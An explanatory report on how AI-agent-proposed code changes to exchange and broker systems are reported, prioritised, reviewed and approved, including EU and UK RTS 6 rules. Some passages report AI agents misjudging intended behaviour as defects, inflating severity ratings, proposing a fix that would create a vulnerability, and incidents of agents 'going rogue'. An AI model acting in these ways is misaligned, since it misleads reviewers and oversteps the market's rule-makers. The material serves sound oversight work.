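# Human review and approval of AI-proposed code changes in financial market systems

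## How a proposed code change reaches a live market system

A market system is software that trading depends on. Exchanges, brokers, banks and clearing houses constantly change this software to fix faults, follow new rules or make it faster. Until recently, people found most of the faults and wrote nearly all of the code. AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, now do part of both jobs. In human review and approval, people with the right knowledge examine a change proposed by an AI agent and accept or reject it before it handles real orders and money.

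### The systems, and why their faults are costly

A share order usually starts at a broker, where an order router chooses which exchange or other venue to send it to. Before the order leaves, a risk check compares it with limits on size, price and credit, and blocks it if it breaks one, for example because someone typed three extra zeros. At the exchange, a matching engine keeps the list of waiting buy and sell orders and pairs them. Most stock exchanges rank orders by best price, then by time of arrival.

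At that point a trade exists but nobody has paid. A clearing system works out what each firm owes. In many markets a clearing house also becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and collects collateral from both sides in case one of them fails. A settlement system then exchanges the securities for the cash, normally one business day after the trade in the United States.

Much of this happens too fast for anyone to intervene. Basar (2026), in *Nasdaq Advances ‘Always-On’ Markets*, reported a delay of 19 microseconds on Fusion, the platform that runs most of Nasdaq's options markets. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, roughly 13,000 times as long. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) processes more than a trillion messages on a peak trading day, according to American Banker's *How the New York Stock Exchange deploys Anthropic's Claude*, or over 11 million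 a second averaged over 24 hours. A wrong line of code can therefore produce many wrong results before the first alarm. In 2012, for example, a faulty release cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour.

Other firms act on the results immediately. Prices from a matching engine feed into other traders' algorithms, index values and clearing houses' collateral requirements. Many operators also depend on the same supplier's code. Half of the world's top 25 stock exchanges use Nasdaq's technology, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Embeds AI Capabilities in Surveillance Platform*, and FIA Tech quotes a Nasdaq executive who counted more than 20 clearing houses among the company's customers. Those customers may run different versions and settings, so a defect would not necessarily affect all of them, but it could affect several.

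Executed trades are also hard to take back. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, but only under narrow rules and short deadlines. The buyer may already have resold the shares, in which case cancelling the first trade leaves the buyer owing shares on the second.

### One change, from report to monitoring

In an invented example, an exchange's rulebook lets a trader who reduces the size of a waiting order keep their place in the queue, but the matching engine sends the trader to the back.

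An AI agent compares the code with the rulebook, finds the mismatch and files a proposal. A proposal either reports a defect or suggests an enhancement, and it may or may not include code. This one reports a defect, meaning behaviour that departs from what the specification, the market rules or the law requires. If the agent had suggested letting traders *increase* an order and keep their place, that would be an enhancement, because it would change the required behaviour. Work on speed, cost or ease of maintenance also counts as enhancement. The distinction affects who has to review the proposal, because a good engineer can show that the engine breaks a rule, but whether the rule should change is a question of fairness between traders.

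Next, somebody has to confirm the report. An engineer enters two buy orders at the same price on a test copy of the engine, reduces the size of the earlier one, then enters a small sell order to see which buyer gets the trade. A subject-matter expert, someone who knows what the affected part of the system should do, either technically or under market practice, checks that the rule has no exception for this case. An agent can run the test and draft an interpretation of the rule. The team then ranks the confirmed proposal against its other possible work, and an agent can suggest a ranking.

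The person or agent writing the fix works on a separate copy of the code, not the running engine, and saves the result as a revision, which is one exact version of the code. Version-control software labels each revision with a long string computed from its contents, so changing a single character changes the label. This lets a firm establish exactly which code somebody tested or approved.

The author then opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the team's shared code. Reviewers read the change on a page that shows the old and new lines, their comments and the test results. For the queue fix, a good reviewer would ask what happens when a trader reduces an order to zero, or reduces it and changes the price in the same message. Automated tests often start as soon as the pull request opens, so review and testing overlap. The team can make some of those tests required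 checks, and the platform that hosts the code then blocks the merge until they pass. Agents can write the tests, run them and comment on the pull request as reviewers.

Review and approval are separate acts, although the same person often does both with one click. A reviewer looks for faults, while an approver gives permission and may have to answer for it later. An approval gate blocks a change until stated conditions are met, often including a person's approval. A firm may set one gate before the merge and another before the release.

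Merging adds the queue fix to the shared code, but traders get the old behaviour until the firm releases the new version into the production environment. This environment consists of the machines, settings and data that handle real orders, and test environments only imitate it. After the release, staff and software monitor the live engine. If the change causes an incident, meaning a disruption or a wrong result in a live system, the firm can attempt a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier revision but does not correct the trades that went wrong in the meantime.

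An AI agent can now take part in all of these stages. BCG (2025) surveyed about 500 technology and product chiefs on their use of generative AI tools, covering stages from product requirements through coding and testing to monitoring. To release a change, an agent needs only access. Firms have long let scripts install software, and an agent with the same credentials can start those scripts. Approval depends more on authority than on skill. A firm can set up software to approve changes, but its legal duties remain the same.

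### Four ways to divide the work

Firms can combine people and agents in many ways, but most of the combinations come down to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who finds the fault | Who writes the code | Who reviews it | Who lets it go live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports and people fix | AI agent | People | People | People |
| AI writes and people approve | Either | AI agent | People, perhaps with AI help | People |
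| AI writes and another AI reviews | Either | AI agent | A second AI agent | People, relying on the AI review |
| AI writes and software releases | Either | AI agent | Automated checks, perhaps with an AI reviewer | Software, under rules that people set beforehand |

If an AI only reports problems and people write the fixes, a bad agent can waste a lot of their time with false reports, but it cannot by itself put a wrong line into the matching engine. An AI that writes changes for people to approve can introduce such an error if the approver misses it, so much depends on how closely the approver reads. Someone who approves thirty changes in a morning is unlikely to read each one as closely as someone who approves two.

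When another AI reviews a change, a person may still approve its release, relying on a summary and a list of passed checks. The AI that reviewed the change may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote it, particularly if both run on the same model. Under automatic approval, people decide in advance by writing rules for which changes may pass. Software then applies those rules to each change and releases the ones that pass, so nobody needs to look at the individual change.

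In daily work, these arrangements are hard to tell apart. A developer can ask an agent for code, skim it and submit it under their own name, and the pull request will look like code a person wrote. A firm's policy can state that people approve changes when the actual process is closer to review by another AI.

### What banks and exchanges say they do

Banks have mostly given coding agents to professional developers and kept a person responsible for the result. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. BNY lets far more of its staff build with AI, on a governed in-house platform called Eliza.

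Goldman Sachs let traders use advanced coding tools for months before restricting access. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, described an internal policy, updated in October 2026, that reserves the tools for engineers and "strats", the quantitative developers who work between trading and technology. Traders had used the tools for tasks such as monitoring clients' trading flows, and the bank's technology chief had praised such work in July. Goldman cited productivity and risk management, an explanation Cornelißen found thin.

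At Bank of America, AI helps developers write code. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, reported that the bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, has been more conservative about autonomous agents and feels that a rise in incidents of agents "going rogue" has justified his caution. The figure in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) covers pilots of agents in general, so it is a poor guide to how many banks use them to write code, let alone code for trading.

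Exchange operators run the market systems themselves. On the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the NYSE and several clearing houses, chief executive Jeffrey Sprecher told analysts in April that the group was "already deploying AI in production across our organization". He listed code writing first among the uses and said these were not experiments. "In production" here means that staff use the AI tools in their ordinary work. The statement does not establish that code from those tools runs in a live matching engine, and Sprecher named no such system.

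Sridhar Masam, the NYSE's technology chief, told an event hosted by Anthropic that engineers use its Claude models to write code, tests and documentation, American Banker reported. They had also used Claude Code to build a reference implementation (a working model for engineers to follow) of a blockchain-based settlement ledger for tokenized shares. A settlement ledger is a core market system, but this one was not yet live. In April, Intercontinental Exchange was still building the trading platform around it and seeking regulatory approval.

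Nasdaq's clearest example is a trade-surveillance product, which looks for signs of market abuse and does not match or settle trades. Basar reported from the company's investor day in February 2026 that the product's engineers had suggested 12 types of agent for their development work and were deploying four, and that this had shortened the development cycle by about 20%. Nasdaq also gives each agent its own registered identity and can shut down or roll back one agent or a whole fleet.

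The most detailed figures are a year old. In LSEG's *Engineering Transformation and AI Strategy* (2025), Irfan Hussain, chief information officer of the London Stock Exchange's parent group, said that engineers were seeing productivity gains of up to 34% from AI, which they used to write new applications, upgrade old code and automate tests. Releases were up to 25% faster and outages had fallen by 55%. Hussain tracks these two measures together because "more software changes can mean more instability". The fall in outages can't be credited to AI, because over the same period the group moved 96% of its code into a single repository, automated many of its controls and replaced contractors with permanent staff. The figures cover about 14,000 engineers across the group, and Hussain did not separate trading and clearing systems from data products.

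So coding agents are in everyday use at firms that run market systems. One surveillance product has some of its planned agents, and AI has helped with part of the design of a settlement ledger. None of these executives said that agent-written code was running in a live matching engine, clearing system or settlement system. It may well be, since "across our organization" is a broad phrase and engineers who like a tool tend to use it throughout their work. But the executives were speaking to investors or at an AI supplier's event, where they had more reason to stress output than to explain who reviewed which code.

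The pressure on reviewers comes from the volume of code. Developers at more than 500 organisations, most of them presumably outside finance, estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in early 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. McMurray (2026), in *Stripe's top engineers are producing 10x as much as they did*, reported that one engineer at Stripe, a payments company, merged more than 600 pull requests in half a year, all written with AI. That is about 23 a week, compared with an average of 2.3 per developer in 2024. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each one, reviewing this engineer's work would take eleven and a half hours a week.

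A stock exchange's matching engine should change far less often than Stripe's code, but the same imbalance exists between how fast people can write changes and how fast they can check them. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argued that people can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, and that banks need new ways to verify that a change is safe. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reported in October that banking regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to scrutinise AI agents.

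A firm that wants agents to work on a market system therefore has to decide who should review a change and what that person needs to know. It also has to decide how to rank and approve proposals when agents can produce hundreds of them, and what must be in place before any change goes live without a person having read it.

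## What a defect report or enhancement proposal must show, and which come first

Anyone ranking a proposal first needs to know whether it reports a defect or suggests an enhancement. Only a defect breaches a requirement, so a defect report must establish both what the system does and what it is required to do.

An agent can learn what a system does by reading and running the code, but the requirement is harder to find because code only sometimes records why it was written that way. A line that discards a fraction looks the same whether it is a programmer's mistake or an exact implementation of a market rule. Up-to-date comments and tests help, although a test can repeat the programmer's misreading of the rule. An agent that has only the code has to guess the requirement.

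### A rounding error that may be a rule

Suppose an exchange ends each day with a closing auction, which collects orders and executes them together at a single price. Buyers want 2,000 shares at that price and sellers offer 1,000, so each buyer should get about half of their order. Buyer A asked for 900 shares, B for 600 and C for 500, and C's order arrived first. Exact halves would be 450, 300 and 250, but the matching engine allocates 400, 300 and 300.

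An agent reads the code and finds that the engine rounds each buyer's allocation down to a multiple of 100, which gives 400, 300 and 200, and then gives the 100 leftover shares to the earliest order. The agent reports that A is 50 shares short and C has 50 too many. It attaches a test that reproduces the result every time and a fix that allocates single shares. The arithmetic is right and the test works, but whether the engine has a defect depends on the rulebook, which the agent may not have read.

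| What the rulebook requires | Required result (A, B, C) | Engine's 400, 300, 300 | Agent's 450, 300, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proportions | 450, 300, 250 | Defect | Correct fix |
| Multiples of 100, leftover to the earliest order | 400, 300, 300 | Correct | Breaks the rule |
| Multiples of 100, leftover to the largest order | 500, 300, 200 | Defect | Also breaks the rule |
| Nothing about rounding | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

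If the rulebook gives the leftover shares to the earliest order, the proposed "fix" is an enhancement, because it changes the rules of the market. At $40 a share, it moves $2,000 of stock from C to A in this auction, and it would affect other traders similarly on other days. Rounding to 100 may be a poor rule, but the people who set the market's rules should decide that, and an engineer who merges the change as a bug fix bypasses them.

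If the leftover should go to the largest order, the agent is right that the existing code has a defect, but its proposed fix is also wrong. If the rulebook doesn't cover this, an expert in market practice has to find out what the exchange has told traders and what traders have come to rely on.

Giving the agent the rulebook helps a lot, but it won't settle every case, because exchanges also set requirements in circulars, exemptions and technical guides, some of which are out of date.

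Agents tend to report problems like rounding. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 open-source projects for bugs, then compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes.

Mistaking intended behaviour for a fault is also common. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including 3,000 in which AI played some part. About 25% of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described behaviour the maintainers expected. People make this mistake too. The clearer difference was that rejected AI-involved reports had more incorrect claims and more failures that nobody could reproduce than other rejected reports did.

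EvilTester's *AI Interactive Web Application Review* (2026), a software tester's account, describes agents that explored a web application and raised four to six issues per session. The tester sorts these issues by hand into design choices and real faults before any AI works on them, because an AI that once acted directly on such reports made the wrong design decision.

### What a defect report needs

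A defect report should contain five things before it takes up an expert's time:

- A failure that someone else can reproduce, with the exact inputs, the command that runs them and the result. For the auction, that means every order with its size, price and arrival time.
- The rule that the behaviour breaches, with its text and number. An agent that can't find one should file a question instead.
- The revision in which the failure occurs, and whether the same revision is running in production.
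- The conditions that trigger it. The rounding matters only when buyers want more than sellers offer (or the reverse) and the exact allocations are not multiples of 100.
- The result of a search for duplicates, including old reports that the team has already rejected. Otherwise an agent can raise the same rounding "error" every month.

Some evidence supports most of this list. Liu and colleagues studied 68,773 reports, mostly without AI involvement, that had received a clear verdict from maintainers. When a report failed to identify the affected component, the odds that maintainers judged it valid were about a third lower. Leaving out the trigger, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce was associated with odds 17% to 21% lower. A missing summary made no measurable difference. When reporters used AI to reproduce and test a failure, the odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high,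 but using AI to write the report had no clear effect. These are correlations, and careful reporters probably do several of these things well at once.

Somebody should also run the reproduction before passing it on, since this takes little effort. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 openly AI-generated reproductions (24%), compared with 5% of the others, though the sample is tiny.

The report should separate the observed failure from the agent's explanation and its proposed code. Maintainers rejected about a third of the proposed fixes even in reports they had confirmed as valid. An expert who agrees that the auction misallocates shares can still reject the patch. The report should also be short. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he complained that every AI-written report now runs to hundreds of lines, and asked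 for a brief opening paragraph written by a person.

Liu and colleagues tried similar rules. They used AI with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, to find bugs and submitted 53 reports. Each report included the version, the component and the smallest input that caused the failure, and a person checked it before submission. Maintainers confirmed 37 of them, or 70%, compared with 26% of the AI-discovered bugs in the main dataset. The rules probably explain only part of the difference, because fuzzing tends to produce crashes, which are much easier to confirm than a misread market rule.

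### What an enhancement needs

An enhancement doesn't fix a rule breach, so the proposal has to give another reason for the change. It should identify who would gain and anyone who would lose. For example, if traders could increase a waiting order without losing their place in the queue, those at the front would gain at the expense of everyone behind them.

An enhancement proposal also needs a measured gain. Suppose an agent cuts the time taken by one step in an order router by 30%. If that step takes 2 of the router's 50 microseconds, the total time falls by only 0.6 microseconds, or about 1%. The measurement should therefore cover the full path, using recorded traffic from a busy day.

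Finally, an enhancement needs a sponsor, a named person who wants the change, will answer questions about it and takes responsibility for maintaining it. Proposals without a sponsor tend to go unresolved. Liu and colleagues found that, of 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that closed within 90 days, 96 closed without a clear verdict. They suggest that the lack of a responsible human contact may be one reason. A busy team has even less reason to reply to an enhancement proposal than to a bug report.

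### How many AI-raised reports are valid

The figures have improved quickly, but they depend heavily on what counts as valid. When curl announced in January 2026 that it would stop paying for security reports, the share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) had fallen below 5%. By April it was back at 15% to 16%, around the level before AI, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By October, invented reports had practically disappeared, and all of the hundreds of recent submissions had involved AI.

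In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure.

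In the 101 projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the share of AI-involved reports judged valid, among those with a clear verdict, rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter between early 2024 and September 2026. That share was 61% over the whole period, compared with 51% for other reports, but the gap disappeared when they compared reports from the same project and quarter. The share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Maintainers confirmed 26% of the bugs that AI itself discovered, rejected 12% and left 62% without a clear verdict.

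AI laboratories report much higher rates. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 findings that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them valid. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings reviewed by November 2 had been judged valid. The later figure covers all severities and several models, so the higher rate doesn't clearly show an improvement.

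Both figures measure something narrow. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true positives to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, though some of the rest were recent and patches take time.

The gap between bugs that are real and bugs worth fixing was even wider in the *PROBE* experiment. A panel of AI judges accepted 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs, and it agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings on which both reached a verdict. But at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed during the 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimated that, at the maintainers' pace, more than two-thirds of the valid findings would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

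A careful agent that has reproduced the behavior it reports is now usually right that the behavior is odd, but much less often right that it matters. None of these figures comes from a matching engine or a clearing system, where more of the requirements are in documents outside the code. A firm should therefore record how often its own experts confirm each agent's reports, separately for each type of fault.

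### Severity, priority and the limits of a security scheme

Severity is how much harm a fault does when it occurs, and priority is how soon the team should work on it. A severe fault in a system that the firm will switch off on Friday may not be worth fixing, while a trivial error in a regulatory report may be urgent if the report is due tomorrow.

Agents are poor judges of severity. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells tools for prioritising security flaws, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The maintainers rated 51.3% of them high or critical. Claude gave those ratings to 91.5%, which is too many for its ratings to be much use in sorting reports. Stenberg sees the same weakness at curl but adds that human reporters have it too.

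For security flaws, organisations can use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads an analyst through a decision tree to a priority. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out the version for organisations that run the affected software. CERT/CC is a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The analyst answers four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
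2. How exposed is the system to attackers?
3. Can attackers automate the attack?
4. How much would it harm people's safety and the organisation's essential work?

Each combination of answers leads to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. For the people who write the fix, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* defines "scheduled" as work done within regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" as work that takes resources from other projects, and "immediate" as work that uses all available resources. Analysts who give the same answers reach the same priority, and anyone who disagrees with the priority can point to the answer they dispute.

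The scheme fits trading faults badly because most of them have no attacker. Ordinary orders trigger the auction rounding, so exploitation is rated "none". *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of the SSVC documentation, then assigns defer or scheduled unless the human impact is very high. An auction that gave shares to the wrong buyers every afternoon would probably wait for regular maintenance. The top level of harm in the *SSVC Calculator* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes the collapse of social systems such as the "financial grid", but most trading faults are costly or unfair without being nearly that severe.

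SSVC also does not account for the chance that a report is mistaken, the expert time the report needs, legal deadlines or fairness between traders. An exchange can adapt SSVC, since CERT/CC expects teams to choose decision points that reflect their own concerns and to set their own tolerance for risk. For example, the exchange could ask how often normal trading triggers the fault instead of whether anyone is exploiting it.

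### When the queue grows every week

Suppose a firm's agents raise 400 reports a week. The team can't reproduce 250 of them, and another 70 repeat earlier reports. That leaves 80 for the experts, who have time for 60, so the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 260 after 13 weeks. A report at the back of the line then waits more than four weeks, however serious it is.

Better agents can make the backlog worse. If only 150 reports fail to reproduce and the duplicates stay at 70, 180 reach the experts and the backlog grows by 120 a week. Curl had a similar problem after the junk reports stopped. For several days in October it received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg spent most of the week sorting them (*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026)). Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to slides from Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability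 reports* (2026). Anthropic has the same bottleneck before it sends reports. It calls human triage the limiting step, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate findings by November.

Agents can take over much of the work of reproducing failures and finding duplicate reports. The team should still keep the 250 reports it could not reproduce, because some faults depend on timing or on rare market conditions. Someone should look again at an unreproduced failure if two unrelated reports describe it or an incident resembles it.

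A firm controls the agents that produce its reports, which an open-source project largely does not. It can run them less often, point them at the riskiest code or cap the number of reports each one has open. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time. Without such a limit, the firm must find a third more expert time or leave 20 of each week's reports permanently unexamined, in which case it should choose which ones.

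### Ranking by benefit per expert-hour

One way to choose is to estimate the expected benefit of each proposal over a year and divide it by the expert time it needs. For a defect:

expected benefit per hour = (chance the report is right × chance the fault triggers in a year × loss if it does) ÷ expert-hours

An agent reports that the engine drops some orders when an auction restarts after a trading halt, but the rulebook may require the engine to drop them. In the invented figures below, this auction fault is rarer than the rounding problem. When ranking an enhancement, reviewers use its yearly gain in place of a defect's chance of being triggered and the loss it would cause.

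| Proposal | Expected benefit | Expert time | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction fault | 0.6 × 0.1 × $5m = $300,000 | 6 hours | $50,000 |
| Speed improvement | 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000 | 10 hours | $10,000 |
| Logging fault | 0.95 × $2,000 = $1,900 | 15 minutes | $7,600 |

The auction fault comes first even though it has a 40% chance of being a false alarm and will probably not trigger this year. Dividing value by time matters most for the logging fault. The speed improvement is worth more than 50 times as much in total, but the logging fault takes so little time that the two are close in value per hour. A team with a spare quarter of an hour should deal with the logging fault.

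The order in which experts do the work also affects the benefit per hour. Suppose they could settle whether the engine should drop those orders by spending half an hour with the rulebook. They would then spend the other five and a half hours only if the report was right. Their expected time would fall to 0.5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.8 hours, and the benefit per hour would rise to about $79,000. It is usually better to start with a quick question that could end the inquiry. For defects raised by agents, that question is often whether a rule requires the behaviour.

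All of these inputs are estimates, and an error in one can change the ranking. If the auction loss were $500,000 instead of $5m, the fault would fall to $5,000 an hour and come last. The agent that raised a report should therefore not be the only source of the loss figure, given how readily Claude rated findings high or critical. The firm can estimate the chance that a report is right from its own record of that agent's past reports.

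### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is least reliable for rare, extreme losses. A settlement fault might have a 0.5 chance of being real, a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering in a year, a potential loss of $2bn and a need for 20 hours of expert time. Its expected benefit is $100,000, or $5,000 an hour, which ranks it below the logging fault. But nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, and at 1 in 1,000 the settlement fault ties with the auction fault at $50,000 an hour.

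The average also doesn't show that a firm can absorb a thousand losses of $2m spread over many years but might not survive a single loss of $2bn. Other firms would bear some of that loss, and the operator's estimate may leave out their share. Reports with a plausible worst case above a set amount should go to an expert, whatever their rank.

Deadlines don't fit the formula either. A missing field in a regulatory report may cost nothing until a new rule takes effect, and then put the firm in breach. If the change needs 12 hours of expert time and two weeks of testing, the team should count back from the deadline and reserve the time. A firm that knows it is already breaking a rule shouldn't give the fix low priority just because the likely fine is small.

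The formula also treats every report as separate. Five reports worth $3,000 each, at four hours apiece, score $750 an hour. If they share one cause that an expert can deal with in five hours, the group scores $3,000 an hour. Faults that may do little harm alone can also be dangerous together. If a router sometimes resends an order after a delay and the risk check misses repeats, the firm can send the same order again and again. Someone should regularly read the low-ranked reports for each system together.

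A fix can also do harm, so small gains in speed or tidiness are often not worth a change to a system that works. CERT/CC includes negative side effects among the factors to weigh before deploying a security patch. Suppose that releasing the speed improvement carries a 2% chance of a $5m incident. The team would release it only if the gain proved real, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.02 × $5m, or $50,000. That halves the benefit to $5,000 an hour and puts the improvement below the logging fault. With the same release risk, the auction fault still scores $40,000.

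### Who may override the ranking

The firm should name in advance the people who have authority to overrule the ranking. A compliance officer could move up anything with a legal deadline, and a risk officer anything with a ruinous worst case. The person responsible for the market's rules should be able to hold a reported "defect" whose fix would change those rules until the rule-makers have decided. During a live incident, whoever leads the response can set the ranking aside. Urgent security patches need their own faster route.

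Neither the agent that raised a proposal nor its sponsor should be able to move it up the queue alone, since both already favor it, but they can still object to its ranking. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can challenge curl's decision that a report is not a vulnerability, and the maintainers will reassess it if the argument is convincing.

Moving a proposal down the ranking needs more care than moving it up, because a mistake can leave a dangerous fault in place without anyone noticing. Whoever moves a proposal down should record their name, the reason and a review date. If experts overrule the ranking every week for the same reason, the firm should change the ranking formula.

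## Material changes and what financial rules require

Financial rules distinguish AI that trades from ordinary trading software that an AI has edited. AI that trades uses a learned model to decide what to buy, when, or at what price while the system runs. An AI agent that fixes an order router has only edited fixed instructions, so the firm that merges the fix has changed its software but has not started using AI to trade.

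The EU's AI Act mostly regulates systems that are themselves AI. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, explained in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that a trading system must comply with the Act if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition depends on whether the running system infers its outputs from the data it receives, and a router with fixed rules does not. However, a recital to the Act excludes systems that use rules defined only by "natural persons", so a lawyer could still argue that the exclusion doesn't cover rules that an agent wrote. Even trading by AI currently falls outside the Act's high-risk category, although the EU reviews that category every year.

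Most of the duties that matter for a code change come from other rules, which apply whether a person or an AI wrote the change. ESMA says that an investment firm remains fully and solely responsible for compliance when it uses third-party algorithms or tools, so the firm cannot excuse a breach by saying that a model wrote the code.

### The EU and UK rules for algorithmic trading firms

The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It binds investment firms that trade by algorithm, meaning that a computer sets at least one detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The UK kept its own copy when it left the EU. Exchanges follow a separate standard, RTS 7, so RTS 6 covers a broker's trading algorithm but not an exchange's matching engine.

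Suppose a broker's algorithm splits large client orders into small ones and spreads them over the trading day. An agent finds that the algorithm ignores early closing times before public holidays, which leaves part of the order untraded, and it writes a fix. RTS 6 then requires four things:

1. Someone must review the change before it reaches the production environment, if the change is material. Senior management designates the reviewer, and the depth of the review must be in proportion to the size of the change (Article 11(1)).
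2. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or "substantial update" of the algorithm (Article 5(2)).
3. The firm must have procedures for telling the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk staff about any change to what its systems do (Article 11(2)).
4. The firm must keep a record of each material change that shows when someone made it, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was (Article 5(7)).

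The regulation also has rules on separate test environments, trading limits and a "kill" function that cancels all open orders.

Neither Article 5 nor Article 11 of RTS 6 requires the approver to be a different person from the author, and one designated person could both review and authorise a change. RTS 6 does separate trading desks from supporting functions such as risk and compliance, but an engineer who wrote the holiday fix and was also a designated person could approve it without breaching the wording of either article.

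ESMA counts a "smart" order router as algorithmic trading if it sets anything beyond the choice of venue, but not a simple one that only picks the venue. However, Article 11 covers the whole production environment "related to algorithmic trading", and Article 7 describes that environment as including order routing, market data, risk controls and post-trade processing. If "production environment" has the same meaning in both articles, a material change to a simple router also needs prior review at any firm that trades by algorithm.

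Articles 5 and 11 are old but still current. Their UK versions date from 1 January 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, last updated this chapter of the UK text on 23 October 2025 and changed only Article 9, on firms' annual self-assessments. In the EU, ESMA's February 2026 briefing still relied on Article 5.

### What makes a change material

RTS 6 uses the words "material" and "substantial" in these articles without defining them. ESMA's briefing applies both words to any change that "may alter" how an algorithm, trading system or strategy behaves, how much risk it carries or how well it complies with the rules. The briefing says firms must timestamp, approve and record every such change, and it lists types of change after which they should consider retesting. The examples below are invented.

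| Type of change on ESMA's list | An agent's change that would fit |
|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | Round order sizes to the nearest 100 shares instead of rounding down |
| Execution behaviour | Send orders with a price limit where the algorithm used to accept any price |
| Scope | Let the algorithm trade on a second exchange |
| Risk controls | Raise the order size that triggers an alert |
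| External dependencies | Take prices from a different supplier |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retrain the model that predicts trading volume |

The holiday fix is plainly material, and correcting a spelling mistake in a comment is not. A rewrite that should not change behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose an agent tidies 400 lines of the order-splitting code and reports that the algorithm will do exactly what it did before. Under a literal reading of "may" in the definition, the rewrite is material because a mistake in it could change behaviour. Under a narrower reading, it is material only if the firm expects behaviour to change.

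For code that touches orders, a firm would do better to treat the rewrite as material and review it in proportion to its size. The narrower reading relies on the author's belief that nothing will change, which is what a review should check. The literal reading gives the designated person much more work, especially since agents make tidying easy, but Article 11 keeps this manageable because a small change needs only a light review.

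ESMA's definition comes from a briefing that it announced as a non-binding tool, and national regulators don't have to explain why they depart from it. The briefing isn't meant for UK firms, although the UK text uses the same undefined words. A firm can therefore adopt its own test, but if that test is narrower than ESMA's, an EU supervisor who has read the briefing will probably ask why.

### When small changes add up

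ESMA also warns firms that a series of minor changes "due to recalibrations" can add up to a material change in a model's output without anyone testing it. Recalibrating means resetting the numbers in a model, so ESMA probably did not have coding agents in mind. But small code changes can add up in the same way, and an agent can produce them much faster than a person can.

The broker's order-splitting algorithm accounts for 10% of the trading in a share on a typical day. Each week an agent makes a small adjustment that helps orders finish sooner, and each adjustment raises that figure by 3% of its current level. Under the firm's policy, a change is material if it moves the figure by more than 5%, so none of these adjustments qualifies. After ten weeks, though, the algorithm accounts for 13.4% of trading, a rise of about a third, and is more likely to push prices against the client.

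The policy fails because it compares each revision with the one just before it. If the firm compared each revision with the last one it had fully tested, the second adjustment would bring the total to 6.1% and trigger a retest. Even then, the algorithm could change a lot over several retests while passing each one, so whoever approves a revision should also see the total change since the firm first approved the strategy.

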